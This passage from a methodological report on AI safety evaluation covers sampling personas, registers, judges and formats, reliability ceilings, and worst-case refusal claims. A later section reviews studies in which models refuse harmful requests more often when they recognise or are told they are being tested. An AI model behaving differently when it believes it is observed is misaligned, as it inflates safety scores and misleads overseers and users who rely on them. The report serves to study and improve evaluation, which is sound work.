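| 1 | 380 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 38 | 5.1 |
| 38 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 380 | 1 | 2.2 |

The last design estimates the average most precisely, but it requires writing 380 personas. It also provides almost no information about any particular persona, so it can't identify the ones that make the model unsafe.

With 380 requests, the usual confidence interval extends about 4.3 points either way, but it accounts only for variation between requests. If personas' effects follow a normal distribution, an interval from one randomly chosen persona would contain the model's true average about 23% of the time. With 3,800 requests, the interval would be narrower and would contain it only about 8% of the time. In Messing's simulations, 95% intervals from one prompt wording, one judge and one temperature contained the true value 45% of the time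 with 20 items and 5% with 2,000. Averaging over several wordings, judges and temperatures raised this to about 95%. Messing made the three effects equally large for the demonstration, so real figures would differ.

For rankings, the same arithmetic sets a ceiling on reliability. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives it for benchmarks that use a language model as judge. As the number of items grows, every error term that involves items shrinks towards zero, but the interaction between the tested model and the judge does not. With one judge, G can therefore never exceed

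σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mj)]

where σ²(mj) is that interaction. The formula works for any kind of condition. For the persona data, the ceiling with one persona is about 0.45.

Anand measured the ceiling using 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) and nine judges. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, the ceiling was 0.60, and reaching 0.80 with 30 items would take 25 judges. Three of the nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, were used only to study disagreement. With the six current models as judges, the ceiling rose to 0.798 and five judges were enough. Anand therefore calls a reliability figure undetermined unless the evaluator states which judges it covers. A figure is likewise undetermined unless the evaluator states which personas and registers it covers.

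### What published projections recommend

Kishore's tutorial from November 2026 compares ways to allocate a fixed number of ratings. Four ratings per text gave a G of 0.88 when they came from two prompt wordings and two models, and 0.84 when they came from four wordings and one model. Both are higher than the 0.78 from five repeated runs. These figures are simulated and aren't a guide to any real model.

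Using 141 real safety responses, Messing projects that moving from one judge and one wording of the judging instructions to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Repeating the whole evaluation nine times with fresh responses would cut it by 67%, but Messing's design reuses the same 141. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the starting design and reduce the standard error by only another 3%. The projection does not cover how many personas or registers to test.

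Anand recommends spending on judges before items, while Messing finds that doubling the items reduces the variance most, by 38.7%. However, Messing's calculation starts from a design that already has three judges, and it treats them as fixed, so a judge who is stricter overall adds no error. Anand treats judges as a sample from a larger group and asks how well the benchmark ranks systems. An evaluator who wants a claim to hold for other judges should follow Anand on this point.

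Changing the task can take less work than adding conditions. When Anand replaced a generic scoring guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two responses was better raised the ceiling to 0.986, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Such comparisons could help rank models by safety, but they don't measure the rate of unsafe responses, which a level claim needs.

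*Safety Under Scaffolding* projects that G would rise from 0.25 with four scaffolds and four benchmarks to 0.51 with eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks. Nearly all of that rise comes from the extra benchmarks. If that pattern continued, reaching 0.80 would require nearly 50 benchmarks by this report's rough calculation, but the starting estimate is too uncertain to plan around.

### Uncertain components make the answer uncertain

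A D study treats the estimated components as exact. For the persona data, a G of 0.80 requires six personas if the model component is 0.0035. But the 95% interval for that component runs from about 0.001 to 0.05, so the number needed could be anywhere from 19 down to one.

The projected standard error of a level is steadier because it does not depend on the model component. It depends mainly on the persona component, which is estimated from 25 personas instead of four models. A standard approximation puts the number of personas needed for a standard error of two points between 36 and 96. Anand found the same contrast with many more systems. The bootstrap interval for the smallest detectable difference was about 7% either way, while the interval for the variance between systems was more than 100%. Both results are reasons to plan an evaluation around a standard error or a detectable gap, and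 to treat G and Φ as rough guides.

A pilot study can provide the variance components, but a very small one estimates them poorly. With three conditions, the true standard deviation between conditions could be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it. With ten, the range is 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

Messing projected variance from a pilot of 30 items and three prompt wordings and compared it with the result from the full 150 items and five wordings. The projection was within 5.8% of the full result for one scoring method and 25.5% too low for another. The pilot correctly identified the largest sources of variance in both cases. Because it was a subset of the full data, a separate pilot would probably do somewhat worse.

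### Combining persona, register and format

Most claims about a model cover several facets at once. In a fully crossed design, every persona appears with every register and every response format. With P personas, R registers and F formats, the error variance of one model's level is

[σ²(p) + σ²(mp)]/P + [σ²(r) + σ²(mr)]/R + [σ²(f) + σ²(mf)]/F + interactions between facets

where p, r and f stand for persona, register and format. Each interaction between facets is divided by the product of their numbers, such as P × R for persona and register.

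Ten personas, four registers and three formats make 120 conditions, so running 300 requests in each takes 36,000 responses per model. The 120 conditions share only four registers, so averaging over them divides the register variance by four, not 120. If a model's score varies across registers with a standard deviation of six points, the standard error of its average is at least three points, however many personas the evaluator adds. Register adds no error to the average if it is a fixed facet, meaning that the evaluator is interested only in the four registers tested.

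A nested design can give a precise average with 60 conditions instead of thousands. The evaluator writes 60 personas and gives each one its own register and format, chosen at random from a long list. But if the model does badly with a pirate who writes in slang, the evaluator can't tell whether the persona or the slang caused it.

A fractional design includes only some of the combinations, selected so that each setting of one factor appears equally often with each setting of every other factor. The example covers three user personas, three registers and three formats with nine conditions instead of 27. The cells show the response format.

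| | Formal letter | Casual message | Newspaper prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No persona** | Free answer | List | One sentence |
| **Nurse** | List | One sentence | Free answer |
| **Student** | One sentence | Free answer | List |

Each format appears once with each persona and once with each register, so the average effects of persona and register don't explain the average difference between formats, but particular combinations of the two still could. If models are unusually strict when a nurse writes formally, and the design tests that combination only with a list, lists will seem to raise refusal. Fractional designs therefore work well only when such interactions are small. None of the studies described so far crossed persona, register and format, so a pilot should include some fully crossed combinations before an evaluator relies on a fractional design.

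A simple compromise is to randomly draw a persona, a register and a format separately for each request, much as Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues drew combinations of persona and paraphrase. The design then doesn't tie any particular combination to one facet, and a statistical model can estimate the main effects and the larger interactions.

### Average claims and claims about every condition

All the calculations so far concern averages. A developer might instead want to claim that no persona or register pushes unsafe compliance above some stated limit. A precise average can't support this claim, because a few very bad conditions barely change the average.

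Suppose that a share q of the conditions in the universe breaks refusal. The chance that n randomly chosen conditions include none of them is

(1 − q)^n

| Conditions tested | Chance of missing all if q = 10% | If q = 5% | If q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 25 | 7% | 28% | 78% |
| 59 | 0.2% | 5% | 55% |
| 299 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5% |

If refusal holds in all 59 randomly sampled conditions, an evaluator can reject, at the 5% significance level, the hypothesis that it breaks in 5% or more of conditions. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more at the same level takes 299 conditions. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. A sample from a large set of conditions cannot bring this limit to zero, so 299 conditions without a failure support the claim that refusal breaks in fewer than 1% of conditions, but not that it never breaks.

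The calculation also assumes that the evaluator notices every bad condition. Suppose a bad condition makes 20% of responses unsafe and the evaluator sends ten requests under each condition. All ten responses to a bad condition will be safe about 11% of the time, and the evaluator will miss it. The evaluator therefore needs 66 conditions instead of 59, if one unsafe response is enough to prompt a closer look. With only two requests per condition, the evaluator would miss a bad condition 64% of the time and would need 165 conditions.

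Even a small share of conditions that break refusal can matter at scale. If an evaluator samples conditions in proportion to their use and 1% of them break refusal, a service with a million conversations a day has about 10,000 under those conditions.

### Users who search and conditions the test leaves out

The missed-condition formula applies to conditions drawn at random, but a user who wants a harmful answer can search for a condition that breaks refusal. If 1% of conditions do, even random guessing has a 50% chance of finding one within 69 attempts, and most people who search will learn from each failure or copy a method that worked for someone else. A weakness that random tests would almost always miss can become common in use once one person shares it.

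Deliberately chosen conditions can produce far worse results than ordinary ones, as the persona prompts did in Lu and colleagues' experiments. To support a claim about determined users, testers have to search for weaknesses as hard as those users would. Even then, failing to find one is evidence only about that amount of effort and skill, and it can't be converted into a percentage.

Random testing also fails when the evaluator samples from the wrong population. For example, an evaluator might test 299 personas written as short system prompts when the apps that use the model set up their personas with example dialogues or further training. The 5% figure would not apply to those apps, and testing more personas written as system prompts would not fix this. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that testing personas by one method can miss a model's main weakness.

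### Models that recognise a test

Every condition in an evaluation is a test. If models refuse more when they recognise a test, adding conditions won't remove the bias, and a D study can't detect it because there are no non-test conditions to compare.

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, measured how refusal changes when a prompt tells the model about the test. They gave four open-weight models 199 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones in English and five Indian languages. Each request came with a short opening sentence, either alone or followed by one of four notes. The table gives the average change in refusal rate, in percentage points, from the opening sentence alone.

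| Added note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| An AI safety team reviews logged responses | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A configuration tag marks a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a scored safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The explicit statement raised refusal of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, significantly in 23. The increase averaged 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English. The models were medium-sized and answered without written reasoning. A second judge gave similar results.

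This experiment shows that telling a model that it is being tested changes its refusals. It doesn't show how often models recognise an ordinary benchmark as a test, since ordinary benchmarks carry no such label. The model might also have treated the note as an instruction to be careful, without concluding anything about whether its answers have real consequences. The 13.8 points are therefore a better indication of how large the bias could be than of how large it is in published scores.

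Models sometimes remark in their reasoning that a prompt looks like a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared responses that kept such a remark with responses that the model regenerated from just before it. Among responses with no later remark of this kind, keeping a remark about a safety test raised refusal by 3.9 points, while keeping a remark about an abilities test made no significant difference.

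But this comparison leaves out most of the regenerated responses, because about 69% of those in the safety group mentioned a test again. Across all the responses in that group, the published counts give refusal rates of 74.6% with the original remark and 73.5% without it. Deleting that one sentence had little overall effect, perhaps because the model usually reached the same conclusion anyway.

Recognising a test and acting on it also seem to be separate tendencies. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models, 24 of which could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance. Presenting requests as hypothetical lowered outright refusal by 5.8 points and in some cases raised compliance by up to 30 points. A hypothetical framing can change what a request means as well as whether it looks like a test, so these shifts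 are not all due to recognition. Only one of 15 correlations between the study's measures was significant, so an evaluator can't use a model's skill at spotting tests to correct its safety score.

Other research is divided on how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed its compliance with harmful requests. Garg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff that found only a limited effect on behaviour. The size of the bias probably differs between models and kinds of test, so evaluators have reason to measure it for each model.

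An evaluator can also treat the appearance of the prompt as a facet, running the same requests with an explicit test notice, in the usual benchmark style, and in a form copied from real conversations. If refusal falls as the prompts become more realistic, it may be lower still in actual use. If the three rates agree, that is some reassurance, though the model might recognise all three as tests or none of them. Comparing the results with a sample of real conversations, where privacy rules allow it, would be a stronger check.

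### A procedure for choosing the number of conditions

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model answers fewer than 5% of harmful requests unsafely, on average, under the personas that apps give it. The developer first defines the universe of conditions by listing the kinds of app and the ways they set up personas, deciding whether to weight them by use, and stating which judges and registers the claim covers. The developer also decides whether the claim concerns a ranking, an average or the worst condition, since each needs a different calculation.

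The next step is a pilot. Messing recommends at least 30 items, three prompt wordings and five repeats, with two or more judges on part of the data. Kishore suggests six to ten wordings, with two experts checking that they are equivalent. Ten or more personas would be sensible, because persona is likely to be the largest source of variation and a standard deviation estimated from only three personas would be nearly useless. The developer should draw the personas at random from the list, since a hand-picked set could make the variation look larger or smaller than it is.

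The developer estimates the components and their intervals from the pilot. Suppose the model's unsafe compliance rate has a standard deviation of six points across the ten personas. Going by that estimate, the developer needs nine personas for a standard error of two points. But the true standard deviation could be as high as 11 points, which would require 30. Planning for 30 is safer, and it adds little work if each persona gets fewer requests.

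If the standard deviation is still six points in the full study, the standard error with 30 personas is 1.1 points. The measured average then has to be below about 3.1% to support the claim, at the usual 5% significance level, that the true average is below 5%. This threshold is approximate because rates near zero usually have many low values and a few high ones. A test of 30 personas would also miss a weakness that affects 5% of personas about 21% of the time, so a developer who wants to limit the share of bad personas to 5% needs to test at least 59.

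Developers should describe the universe of conditions, how they chose the conditions they tested, and how many of each kind they used. They should give the average score with its standard error, the standard deviation between conditions in percentage points, and the score in the worst condition. They should report every planned condition, including those with poor results. In a simulation based on safety data, Messing found that developers who try several set-ups and publish only the best can gain about six percentage points from noise alone. Publishing the list of conditions before running the test would make this much harder.
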